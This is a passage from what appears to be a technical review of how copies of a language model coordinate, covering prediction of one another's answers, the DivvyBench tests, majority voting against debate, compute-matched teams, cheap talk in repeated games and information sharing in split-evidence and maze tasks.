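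Sampling also makes predicting a twin's answer different from answering the question. In the earlier bug example, a model names the parser 70 per cent of the time and the database code 30 per cent. If a copy predicts its twin's answer by answering the question itself, it will be right 58 per cent of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). If it knows its own probabilities and always predicts "parser", it will be right 70 per cent of the time. Knowing more about itself would not help, because the remaining errors come from its twin's random draws.

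Models can predict their own behaviour to some extent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Laine and colleagues in which several older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, did somewhat well at predicting their own outputs in hypothetical cases. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained other models to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the others did.

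Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning it can use information that an outsider could not get from its behaviour. Song and colleagues disagree. They compared what 21 models said about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave to text. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), they attributed the match between the two to a general similarity between models. On this view, a model is better at predicting models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that Binder and colleagues' result depended on special training, and that a model could achieve it by simulating its own run on the hypothetical prompt, without being able to observe its internal states.

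This dispute matters for questions about introspection but much less for copies. A model might predict itself well through privileged access, similarity or simulation. A copy has the same weights, so it can use the same information and is as similar as another model can be. All of these explanations therefore suggest that another copy is the best predictor of what a copy will do.

Even so, the advantage may be small or absent in a model without the special training. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which a model writes a sentence at a high or low temperature and then judges which it was. The same model and three others also judge the temperature from only the prompt and the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were no better at recognising their own temperature than that of other models. Temperature may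 be an unusually hard case, though, because the program applies it after the network has computed its scores.

Coordination adds a further difficulty because each copy is also predicting the other's choice. Suppose two exact copies must choose different balls, and each predicts the other's choice and then picks something else. Both predict the same ball, say red, and then both pick the same other ball. Their predictions are wrong, however well the model can predict its own behavior in other tasks. If the copies must choose the same ball, both predict red and pick red, so their predictions are correct.

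### Two copies and eight balls

Yuan and colleagues built a test called DivvyBench around this kind of choice. Two copies must collect eight coloured balls from a table within ten steps. At each step they choose simultaneously, without exchanging messages, but they can see earlier choices. In the competitive setting, a copy gets a ball only if the other copy didn't choose it. In the cooperative setting, they get a ball only if both choose it. A third setting mixes the two kinds of ball. An episode counts as a success only if the copies collect everything in time. The researchers apply the same rules to surveying areas from the air and searching a house, for a total of 150 episodes per setting.

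In the competitive setting, copies that draw from the same probabilities will sometimes collide, as in the earlier case of two tasks. Collisions are rarest when all the balls are equally likely. In general, the best chance that $N$ copies choose $N$ different targets out of $K$ in one step is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

For two copies and eight balls this is 7/8. Finishing in the minimum of four steps requires four successes in a row, with eight, six, four and then two balls left. The best chance of that is

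$$\frac78\times\frac56\times\frac34\times\frac12\approx 0.27$$

But the copies need only four successes in ten steps. Two copies that always chose uniformly at random from the remaining balls would manage this about 98 per cent of the time. So the models do so badly in the competitive setting because they don't choose at random, not because of the bound.

At temperature 0, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B using ordinary step-by-step reasoning completed none of the competitive episodes of the ball game. Both chose the same ball, detected the clash, and revised their choices in the same way. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the labels don't specify which balls each copy should take. At temperature 0.7, the labelled copies completed 41 per cent of competitive episodes across the three scenarios.

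Yuan and colleagues then had each copy predict its partner's next choice and respond to the prediction. More than 90 per cent of these predictions were right in the cooperative setting, compared with about 30 per cent in the competitive setting, where seeing the partner's earlier choices did not improve accuracy. This gap fits the argument about red balls, since responding to a prediction tends to make it true in the cooperative setting and false in the competitive one. Sampling explains why some competitive predictions were right. Prediction still raised competitive success to 73 per cent, since even a wrong guess can lead two copies to choose different balls, but it lowered cooperative success.

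In the most successful method, each copy plans for the whole team and does the part that belongs to its own role, without predicting what its partner will do. To make the plan, it first considers whether the scene and the role labels already divide the work. It then works out whether each target requires both copies together, only one copy, or several stages in turn. Two copies reading the same scene tend to derive the same plan, so their similarity helps them take different parts of the work.

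| Reasoning method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Plan from the scene and the role label | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The method depends on the role labels, though each pair provides only a single bit. At temperature 0, copies that planned from the scene completed 100 per cent of competitive episodes with the labels "Leader" and "Follower", 92.7 per cent with "A0" and "A1", and only 0.7 per cent without labels. Raising the temperature without labels increased success only to 12.7 per cent at 0.7 and 11.3 per cent at 1, far below the 98 per cent that uniform random choice would achieve.

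Unlabelled copies at temperature 0 sometimes acted differently from one another. Exact copies would have collided at every step, but these took at least one target in about a fifth of the steps. Rounding differences like those Thinking Machines measured are a likely cause. The copies diverged occasionally, but not often enough to finish the task.

A trivial difference in context can matter more than rounding or sampling. In one variation, Yuan and colleagues showed the second copy the same targets in reverse order. With ordinary reasoning, each copy chose the target that stood out in its own list, so competitive success rose from 41 to 95 per cent and cooperative success fell from 97 per cent to zero. Copies that planned from the scene still completed 93 per cent of cooperative episodes, often by sorting the targets by name, which gives the same result regardless of the original order.

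Yuan and colleagues tested four fairly small open models, and ordinary reasoning worked much better with some than with others. GPT-oss-20B completed 93 per cent of competitive episodes this way. When planning from the scene, each of the four models averaged at least 98 per cent. Copies therefore often fail to divide targets, but how often depends on the model, and a better prompt can largely prevent the failure.

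Prediction can do harm when copies share a resource that can run out. In another of the tests, five copies harvest from one, such as a fish stock, which grows back unless they take too much. Copies that predicted one another expected the others to harvest heavily, so they hurried to harvest first. The resource lasted for 32 per cent of the game on average, compared with 85 per cent when the copies planned from the scene.

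### Programs written separately

Until recently, researchers doubted that language models could coordinate with partners they had never worked with. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine simple tasks, mostly with models from the generation of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast chose their own moves, they failed often at seven of the nine tasks. In a signalling game, telling a model that its partner was an identical instance made coordination worse. When models wrote programs to play the games, the programs played well with copies of themselves but much less well with programs from other runs, even runs of the same model.

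Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, repeated the second kind of test with newer models and got a very different result. They asked each model for a program that would play well with independently written partners, and gave it up to two hours to write, test and improve the program. No run had access to another's work, so a model could test its program only by pairing it with itself or with partners the model had written. Each run received a differently worded prompt, which rules out agreement that depends on identical wording.

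One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table shows average scores over the game's six standard kitchens. The first row is self-play, the traditional training method, in which a neural network learns by playing with copies of itself. Other-Play is a variant designed to avoid arbitrary conventions.

| Method | Score with itself | Score with a partner from another run |
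|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

If the two runs could exchange a message before the game starts, they could agree to use the same program, which would on average raise their score from the figure in the second column to the figure in the first. This would add 188 points for networks trained by self-play, and about 9 points, or 5 per cent of the score, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

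The gap was also small in two card games. In the hardest version of Yokai, with 16 cards, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 8.2 when paired with themselves and 8.0 when paired with programs from other runs. In Hanabi, where players can see everyone's cards except their own, the scores were 19.7 and 19.4. The best traditional methods still did better in Hanabi, scoring about 24.4 with both kinds of partner. Programs by different models also worked well together, so compatibility doesn't require shared weights. The best pairing was usually GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

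The models may have benefited from training data that described these games. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and its programs still beat every traditional method when playing with partners from other runs. The programs also worked well together in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

These results overturn the earlier pessimism about programs, at least for the strongest models. Weaker models still wrote less compatible programs. Compatibility also depends on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to write a program that scored as highly as possible with itself, the more capable models' programs got higher scores, but they also showed a larger gap between their scores with themselves and their scores with programs from other runs. The more capable models were better at inventing conventions that only their own program followed.

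There is less reason for optimism about copies that must make a single choice immediately. Hayler and colleagues found no consistent benefit from newer models or more reasoning in their signalling game, where GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Programs in a cooking or card game can watch their partner's moves and adapt to them, and the two cooks have separate roles. The copies in DivvyBench also had roles and could see earlier choices, but with ordinary reasoning they often failed to use either. Part of the difference probably comes from the strength of the models, and part comes from preparation. Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision seemed essential for consistently high scores between runs, and a copy that has to pick a ball immediately can do neither.

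## Experiments in which copies with the same context exchange messages

When copies answer the same question from the same context, their answers differ only because each copy sampled different reasoning. The copies can use these differences by voting, without exchanging messages. Most experiments that compare voting with discussion find that discussion adds little unless the copies are good at judging one another's arguments.

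### Voting without talking

In majority voting, a program sends a question to the model several times and returns the most common answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers and each copy is right with probability 0.6. The majority of five copies is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68$$

and the majority of 101 copies with probability 0.98. When there are more than two possible answers, voting by many copies works as long as the right answer is the model's most likely one, even if its probability is well below a half.

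This calculation is for one question. A real test mixes questions that are easy for the model with questions that are hard for it, so the copies tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the rest, which still averages 60 per cent. Voting among five copies raises accuracy to 99 per cent on the easy half but lowers it to 16 per cent on the hard half. Overall accuracy is then 58 per cent, slightly worse than with one copy.

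The correlation $\rho$ measures how far the copies fail together. Score each copy 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two copies' scores across the test. In the example it is the variance of the difficulty divided by the variance of a single score, or $0.3^2/(0.6\times0.4) = 0.375$. The effective number of independent votes is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

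so five copies are worth $5/2.5 = 2$ independent votes, and no number of copies is worth more than $1/\rho$, or about 2.7. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, use this quantity to bound the chance that a vote goes wrong. With $K$ possible answers, and a right answer that is more probable than its nearest rival by $\Delta$, the chance is at most $K/(N_{\text{eff}}\Delta^2)$.

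Tran and Kiela's results allow an estimate of $\rho$ for real models. On 1,175 hard factual questions, they counted how often a single copy and a small team of copies of the same model were both right, both wrong, or only one was right. These counts imply a $\rho$ of about 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.64 for Qwen3-30B. At that level, five votes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The answers of two single copies would probably be even more correlated, because the team worked through the questions differently from the single copy.

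*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder sign of the same thing. Five samples from Qwen2.5-7B contained only 1.45 distinct answers on average, and five from Llama 3.1 8B contained 1.92. At least one of Qwen's five answers was right on 79 per cent of questions. If its errors had been independent, that figure would have been 83 per cent even on the hardest benchmark, where one copy was right 30 per cent of the time. It would have been at least 98 per cent on all the others.

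How strongly the copies' mistakes are correlated depends on the task. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 per cent of a set of arithmetic questions correctly on its own and 99 per cent with five votes, as one would expect if its mistakes were independent and rarely led to the same wrong number. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, five votes raised its accuracy only from 78.8 to 80.3 per cent.

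### Why debate can leave beliefs where they were

In a debate, the copies first answer separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again, for one or more rounds. A vote on the last answers determines the final answer. Choi and colleagues use a simple model to explain why debate may not help.

Imagine that a copy's belief is an urn of balls, each marked with a possible answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. After each round it adds one ball for every answer it has read, counting its own. Formally, copy $i$ has a positive number $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ for each answer $k$, and gives answer $k$ with probability $\alpha_i^{(k)}/\sum_j \alpha_i^{(j)}$. (The model reaches this probability by way of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities.)

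Suppose five copies start with identical urns, in which three of the five balls carry the right answer. On average three copies answer correctly, and adding the five answers to each urn gives six right balls out of ten, which is still 60 per cent. If four copies are right, the belief in the right answer rises to 70 per cent, and if only two are, it falls to 50, but the average over all possible outcomes stays at 60.

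In general, let $p$ be a copy's belief in the right answer, $S$ the number of balls in its urn, $n$ the number of answers it reads and $\bar p$ the average belief of the copies that wrote them. Its expected belief after the round is

$$\frac{pS + n\bar p}{S+n}$$

which equals $p$ whenever $\bar p = p$. A quantity whose expected next value is always its current value is called a martingale. The condition $\bar p = p$ is the theorem's symmetry assumption. It holds if the copies are identical and all of them read all the answers, because their urns then stay the same. It can fail if each copy reads only its neighbours in a ring, since different copies then read different answers.

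An ideal reader wouldn't change its belief after reading a message sampled from a copy with the same context, because the message provides no new information about the world. The copies in the urn model, however, change their beliefs at random.

The theorem is about a single copy's accuracy, and the vote can get worse even when that accuracy stays the same. In the example, the vote is right 68 per cent of the time before the discussion and 67 per cent after one round, because the same lucky or unlucky first answers have influenced all five copies. Further rounds increase this shared influence. Liu and colleagues point out that debate reduces the effective number of votes in this way.

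### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues tested debate with five copies on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgements about which of two replies is better. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no messages | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
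| Debate, everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate, each reads only some of the others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| One central copy combines the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting has the best average for both models, but for Qwen its entire lead over two rounds of debate comes from 100 arithmetic questions, where debate scored 76 per cent and voting 99. The two methods are level on the other six benchmarks. For Llama, voting leads on more of the benchmarks. Results were similar with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and with three copies of GPT-4. When the copies had different personas, such as doctor and programmer, debate was slightly ahead in medicine (84 per cent against 82) but far behind in school mathematics.

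Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the final answer from a long response. With an extraction method from earlier research, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75 per cent to 67. When Choi and colleagues told every copy to put its answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94 per cent to 89. Some earlier reports of gains from debate may therefore reflect tidier formatting.

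The average accuracy of the individual copies only partly supports the theorem. For Qwen, it stayed within about a point over five rounds on four of the benchmarks but fell from 49 to 40 per cent in formal logic. On arithmetic, the first recorded round averaged 54 per cent, well below the 81 per cent the model scored alone. A vote on answers that bad could hardly have reached 99 per cent, so this round probably came after the copies had read one another's answers. If so, the first exchange lowered accuracy considerably, which a theory that predicts no change on average doesn't explain.

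### When readers can judge the arguments

The urn model tracks how many copies give each answer, but not their reasons. If copies give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones, their beliefs improve on average. To show how much debate could improve, Choi and colleagues used an answer key to freeze each copy as soon as it gave the right answer, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 83 per cent. They also tested two rules that don't need a key. In one, copies kept an answer that agreed with the majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both rules gave higher averages than ordinary debate, but slightly lower ones than a plain vote.

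Zhu and colleagues have each copy state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and the copies that read its answer weight it by that number. They prove that the average belief in the right answer then rises, provided that more confident answers are more often right. In the urn example, if three of five copies are right, and each right answer adds two balls while each wrong one adds one, belief in the right answer rises from 60 per cent to 9/13, or 69 per cent. Models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers first trained them to report confidence accurately and to use one another's reports.

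They also tried to make the first answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping the five with the most distinct answers among them. This raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in Qwen's starting set from 79 to 91 per cent, but it doesn't help the copies recognise that answer. With both changes, Qwen scored 93.2 per cent on school mathematics, against 90.8 for voting and 84.7 for ordinary debate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 36.1 per cent, against 33.5 for voting and 33.9 for ordinary debate. These gains are modest for a method that used twice as many first answers as the vote, and part of the improvement may come from the extra training.

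Liu and colleagues add the reader's own judgement to the urn model. After reading the debate, a copy adds $m$ balls according to its private critique of the arguments. If a share $c$ of these balls goes to the right answer on average, the expected belief changes by

$$\frac{m(c-p)}{S+n+m}$$

The critique helps only if it is more likely to be right than the copy's existing belief. With $S = n = m = 5$, $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$, the belief rises to 67 per cent. The guaranteed gain shrinks each round because the urn keeps growing.

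To improve the critique, the researchers trained models on disagreements among their own solutions. During training, a model solved a mathematics problem several times, then read two of its solutions, often with conflicting answers, and received a reward if its next answer was right. On four sets of competition problems, five copies of Qwen3-8B trained in the usual way averaged 54.2 per cent by voting and 53.6 after one round of debate. With the new training, they averaged 56.7 by voting and 61.6 after debate, so debate went from lowering the average by 0.6 points to raising it by 4.9. The newly trained model averaged 65.0 without any messages when the researchers took votes over 32 samples on three of the sets and four samples on the fourth, so it isn't clear that debate was the best use of the computation.

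A 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues gives conditions under which debate beats voting. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, restate it and reconcile it with the martingale theorem. In the proof, each answer reflects a hidden concept, which is roughly a way of understanding the problem, and readers infer the concept from all the answers. The main condition is that at least one first answer fits the true concept better than any false one. Suppose readers give the true concept a probability of 0.3. Four copies write answers that would be equally likely under the true concept and a false one, while the fifth writes an argument that is ten times as likely under the true one. The readers' probability rises to

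$$\frac{0.3\times10}{0.3\times10+0.7}\approx0.81$$

although a vote would go four to one the other way. The proof takes for granted that readers can tell how well an argument fits, which is just what the urn model leaves out.

In all these cases, a message helps if its reader can check an argument more easily than find it. Suppose each copy finds a valid proof 20 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake. A majority vote of five copies is then right 6 per cent of the time. But at least one of the five finds the proof 67 per cent of the time, so if the copies exchanged proofs and could reliably recognise a valid one, they would be right that often. The message saves its reader the search, even though an ideal reader of the shared context would learn nothing from it. If the question is about a fact the model recalls unreliably, there may be nothing to check, and the reader can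 do little more than count how many copies gave each answer.

Exchanging messages also doesn't always help when answers can be checked. It hurt the untrained Qwen copies most on arithmetic, even though arithmetic is easy to redo. They apparently accepted wrong answers instead of recalculating.

Yoa and colleagues conclude that copies should talk only when one of them is unsure. In their system, a leading copy answers alone and consults another, which has a different prompt, only if the probabilities of the tokens in its answer suggest doubt. Answers were right 85.5 per cent of the time when every token had a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 50.9 per cent when some token fell below 0.5. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2 per cent this way with about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote of seven scored 86.4 per cent with 5,200 tokens, and an ordinary debate scored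 74.8 per cent with 11,800. Compared with voting, most of the benefit is in using fewer tokens, since the gain in accuracy is only four problems.

### One long chain of reasoning or several short ones

Teams often look better than single copies because they generate more text. Tran and Kiela tried to remove this advantage by giving both the same total budget of reasoning tokens, from 100 to 10,000 per question, not counting prompts and final answers. They used two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every team consisted of copies of one model, arranged in one of five ways:

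- Sequential: a planner splits the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- Subtasks: workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the whole question.
- Debate: two copies answer and then criticise each other.
- Ensemble: several copies answer separately and a judge picks the best answer.

In the first four, another copy combines the results into a final answer. The table shows the average accuracy over all models and questions.

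| Budget in tokens | One copy | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
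| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At budgets of 500 tokens or more, a single copy had the best average score. At the largest budget it led three of the five teams by less than a point, so the safest reading is that the teams had no advantage. Some models were exceptions. On the harder set of questions, for example, debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three to five points above a single copy at every budget of 500 tokens or more.

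At 100 tokens, four of the five teams did better than one copy. Tran and Kiela discount this result because such a small budget produces no useful reasoning in either arrangement. The budgets were only upper limits. Under a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 260 tokens of visible reasoning when working alone and about 530 as a sequential team. The team still did worse, scoring 28.7 per cent against 33.1 per cent for the single copy.

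The reasoning texts suggest why. When only the single copy was right, it had usually stayed close to the wording of the question, while the team had moved on to other people and places. In 23 of these 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the Gemini team's reasoning but not in its final answer. When only the team was right, its wider search had usually found an answer that the single copy never considered.

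Tran and Kiela also argue that teams can match a single copy when that copy uses its context badly. A model that overlooks or confuses parts of a long text is in effect working from $\tilde C$, a poorer version of the full context $C$. The data-processing inequality compares messages only with $C$, so it allows messages made from $C$ to contain more information about the answer than $\tilde C$ does.

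They tested this by damaging the input to Qwen3-30B. The single copy did better when 30 per cent of the tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but the sequential team did better when 70 per cent were. Deleting tokens didn't reverse the order, and the single copy always stayed ahead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences. The test doesn't quite match the argument, since the team apparently received the same damaged text and had no access to the original. It shows that splitting the work into steps can help a model read corrupted text, but not that a team can help when a single copy struggles with a long, clean text.

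### Messages before a repeated game

Two experiments let copies exchange messages before each round of a game. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) added three other games, including the stag hunt. In both, the two players in a pair always ran on the same model, one of four small ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each player could write one non-binding sentence per round, and both sentences appeared at the same time.

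In the first experiment, Lore and Heydari measured only how steady behaviour was, by calculating how far the average rate of cooperation in each round strayed from a smooth curve. Messages made the rate significantly steadier in 17 of 24 combinations of model and story. A group that settled on defection would also count as steady, so this doesn't show that messages made the players more cooperative.

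In the second experiment, messages also changed the players' choices. Players switched from one action to the other between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. With messages, they chose action A (cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma) 18 to 23 percentage points more often, and their average payoffs rose in all four games. Standard theory would not predict the increase in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate is neither self-committing nor self-signalling.

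Most of the effect comes from two models that switched actions in nearly every round when they had no messages. Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94 per cent of the time and Granite 3.3 8B 92 per cent. A player that chose at random in each round, with fixed probabilities, would switch at most half the time, so these models were systematically alternating. Usually both players alternated in step, cooperating in one round and defecting in the next, as one would expect of copies with matching histories. In the prisoner's dilemma this earns each player an average of 2 points a round, whereas steady cooperation earns 3. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 73 for Granite, but by only 14 for Gemma 2 9B and 8 for Falcon 3 7B.

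Lore and Heydari also ran the prisoner's dilemma at temperature 0. Qwen and Granite again alternated in nearly every story without messages, and adding messages stopped this completely or almost completely. If the players' prompts were identical, each player should have received the same sentence it had just written, apart from any effects of rounding. Such a message contains nothing new for the player receiving it, so it could have changed that player's choice only by being added to its context. However, Falcon and Gemma, which were perfectly steady without messages, became unsteady with them in a story about social relations.

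To find out how the messages worked, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. They replaced it with the player's own sentence, presented as its partner's, or with unrelated text, or they removed it. They found two separate effects in Qwen. Messages made the model more certain of its choice within a round, and they made its probabilities drift less from one round to the next.

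## Experiments in which each copy holds part of the information

When each copy holds a different part of the evidence, the copies have to exchange facts through messages. Voting can't replace this, because votes leave out facts that matter only when combined. In experiments, the copies often share their facts poorly, even when each could solve the problem with all the facts in its own context.

The benchmark HiddenBench, by Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), is based on the hidden profile, a test from social psychology. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of the weaker candidate, and each also knows a different point in favour of the stronger one. Together they have enough information to choose correctly, but people tend to discuss what they all know. Chu and Shen report that on problems of this kind, groups of language-model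 agents reached 30.1 per cent accuracy across 15 models, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the information.

Such a score doesn't show where the exchange failed. Chu and Shen distinguish three requirements for a successful exchange. The kind of message the team uses must be able to carry enough information to answer the question (sufficiency), the sender must include the relevant facts (selection), and the reader must draw the right conclusion from them (utilisation). They tested each requirement on artificial problems for which they could calculate the best possible answer. All agents in a team ran on the same model, usually Qwen3.5-27B or the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

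### Honest reports that settle nothing

In the connector example, both copies honestly report a 50 per cent chance of a match, but they can't tell from these reports whether the two types match, as they could if they named the types. Chu and Shen's measure of what probability reports lose, introduced with the agreement theorems, is therefore one bit here.

The measure predicts how much worse a team will do if its members exchange only probabilities. To test it, Chu and Shen gave each of two copies a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the digits matched was a further clue to the answer, but one digit alone gave no information about it. Across nine versions of the task, the predicted loss ranged from zero to one bit. With Qwen3.5-27B, the measured loss was always within 0.020 nats (about 0.03 bits) of the prediction. The smaller model's loss was much further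 from the prediction, because the model misjudged its own probabilities and also made mistakes when it had all the facts.

In a more realistic version of the connector task, an order and a product each had a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating. A program that combined the copies' probabilities by the correct formula was right in 44 of 60 cases. When the program instead forwarded the specifications to a reader, the reader was right in all 60. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining the probabilities, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are incompatible. Even combining exact probabilities gives the right answer for only 46 of the 64.

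Probabilities do suffice when the private observations are independent once the answer is fixed. Three copies each read a sensor that was right 70 per cent of the time, and all three saw the same inspection report. The same formula recovered the exact answer in all 32 cases with both Qwen models. Summarising still saved no tokens, because the probabilities took about 34 tokens to send and the raw readings took 24.

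### Choosing what to send

In the lookup task, one copy has a table that gives a yes-or-no decision for each error code, and the other knows which code has come up. If the copy with the table must write without knowing the code, it has to send about one bit per entry. If the other copy writes first and the table has 64 entries, it can send the code in six bits and get the decision back in one.

Chu and Shen limited the messages to 64 tokens. A program that sent entries in order could fit seven, and these included the requested entry in 29 of 100 cases. The reader had to guess in the other 71 and got 74 right overall. When the copy with the code wrote first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. When every copy knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100.

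The models did worse than the program when they had to choose the entries themselves without knowing the code. Qwen3.5-27B was advised to send at most five entries and sent 4.9 on average, but the requested entry arrived in only 19 cases.

Asking first is unnecessary if the whole table can be shortened to fit in the message. One hexadecimal digit can encode four yes-or-no entries, so 64 entries take 16 digits. The table fitted in this form, and the reader got all 50 sampled cases right. Both copies must know the order of the entries beforehand, and here the task's instructions specified it.

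Copies sometimes failed to select the right facts because of the rules for the exchange. When copies of Qwen3.5-27B took turns discussing the orders and products, they got 53 of 60 right, and in all seven errors a copy had not sent a relevant fact. The first speaker had three relevant facts, all of which would have fit, but the software's instructions recommended sending no more than two. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, failed for a different reason. In 32 of 50 lookup exchanges, the code never reached the reader, nearly always because the copy that knew it sent an empty message. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry arrived.

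### Complete messages and wrong answers

A reader can also get the answer wrong when it has all the information it needs. With 1,024 entries, the complete table in hexadecimal fitted into 256 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B had to find the right digit in a long string and work out which of the four decisions encoded in that digit applied. It succeeded in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when its reasoning limit was raised from 4,096 tokens to 32,768.

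A pair that requested the single entry also scored 25, with far shorter messages. But the exchange's three steps used about eight times as much computation, counted in tokens, as reading the whole table once under the lower limit, so shorter messages do not necessarily mean less computation.

Readers do not reliably notice when information is missing. In the lookup exchanges where copies wrote one after another, Qwen3.5-9B made 18 errors, all in cases where the code had not arrived. In 17 of these cases, it answered with complete certainty.

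### Half a maze each

In Chu and Shen's tasks, software copied the chosen facts into a fixed format, so it was clear what each fact referred to. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) left the copies to work out how to describe things. They tested 32 models on mazes drawn as six-by-six grids of symbols. Each of two copies received a map with about half of the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies had up to 50 turns to find a route and had to agree on every move.

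Each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the two half-maps side by side. These solo tests separate the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of talking about them. Half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did clearly worse with the half-maps. When two copies had to share the work, nearly all the models did worse than they had alone.

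The table gives results for some models, each paired with a copy of itself. Progress is the share of the shortest route that the pair had covered by its last valid position, so 1 means the pair reached the goal.

| Model | Average progress | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
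| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve these mazes alone, so its 1 per cent mostly reflects a failure to communicate. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, had almost no gap between solo and joint performance, and the scoring software caused its few recorded failures. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's result suggests that the best models released since may no longer have a gap on a task this simple.

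A model can score higher with a different model than with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.48 when paired with itself. Paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 0.86 when Gemini wrote first and 0.68 when Claude wrote first. Two copies of Claude sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on. In other runs they split up to explore separately, which the scoring software could not handle, so the 0.48 average is probably somewhat too low.

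### Why a copy can misread a copy

In one failed exchange between two copies of Grok 3, the first copy listed the open cells as pairs of numbers, with the row first, but didn't state the order, and the second read them with the column first. The second copy therefore took "(1,2)", which meant row 1, column 2, as row 2, column 1, which its own map showed as a wall. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither revealed the mistake.

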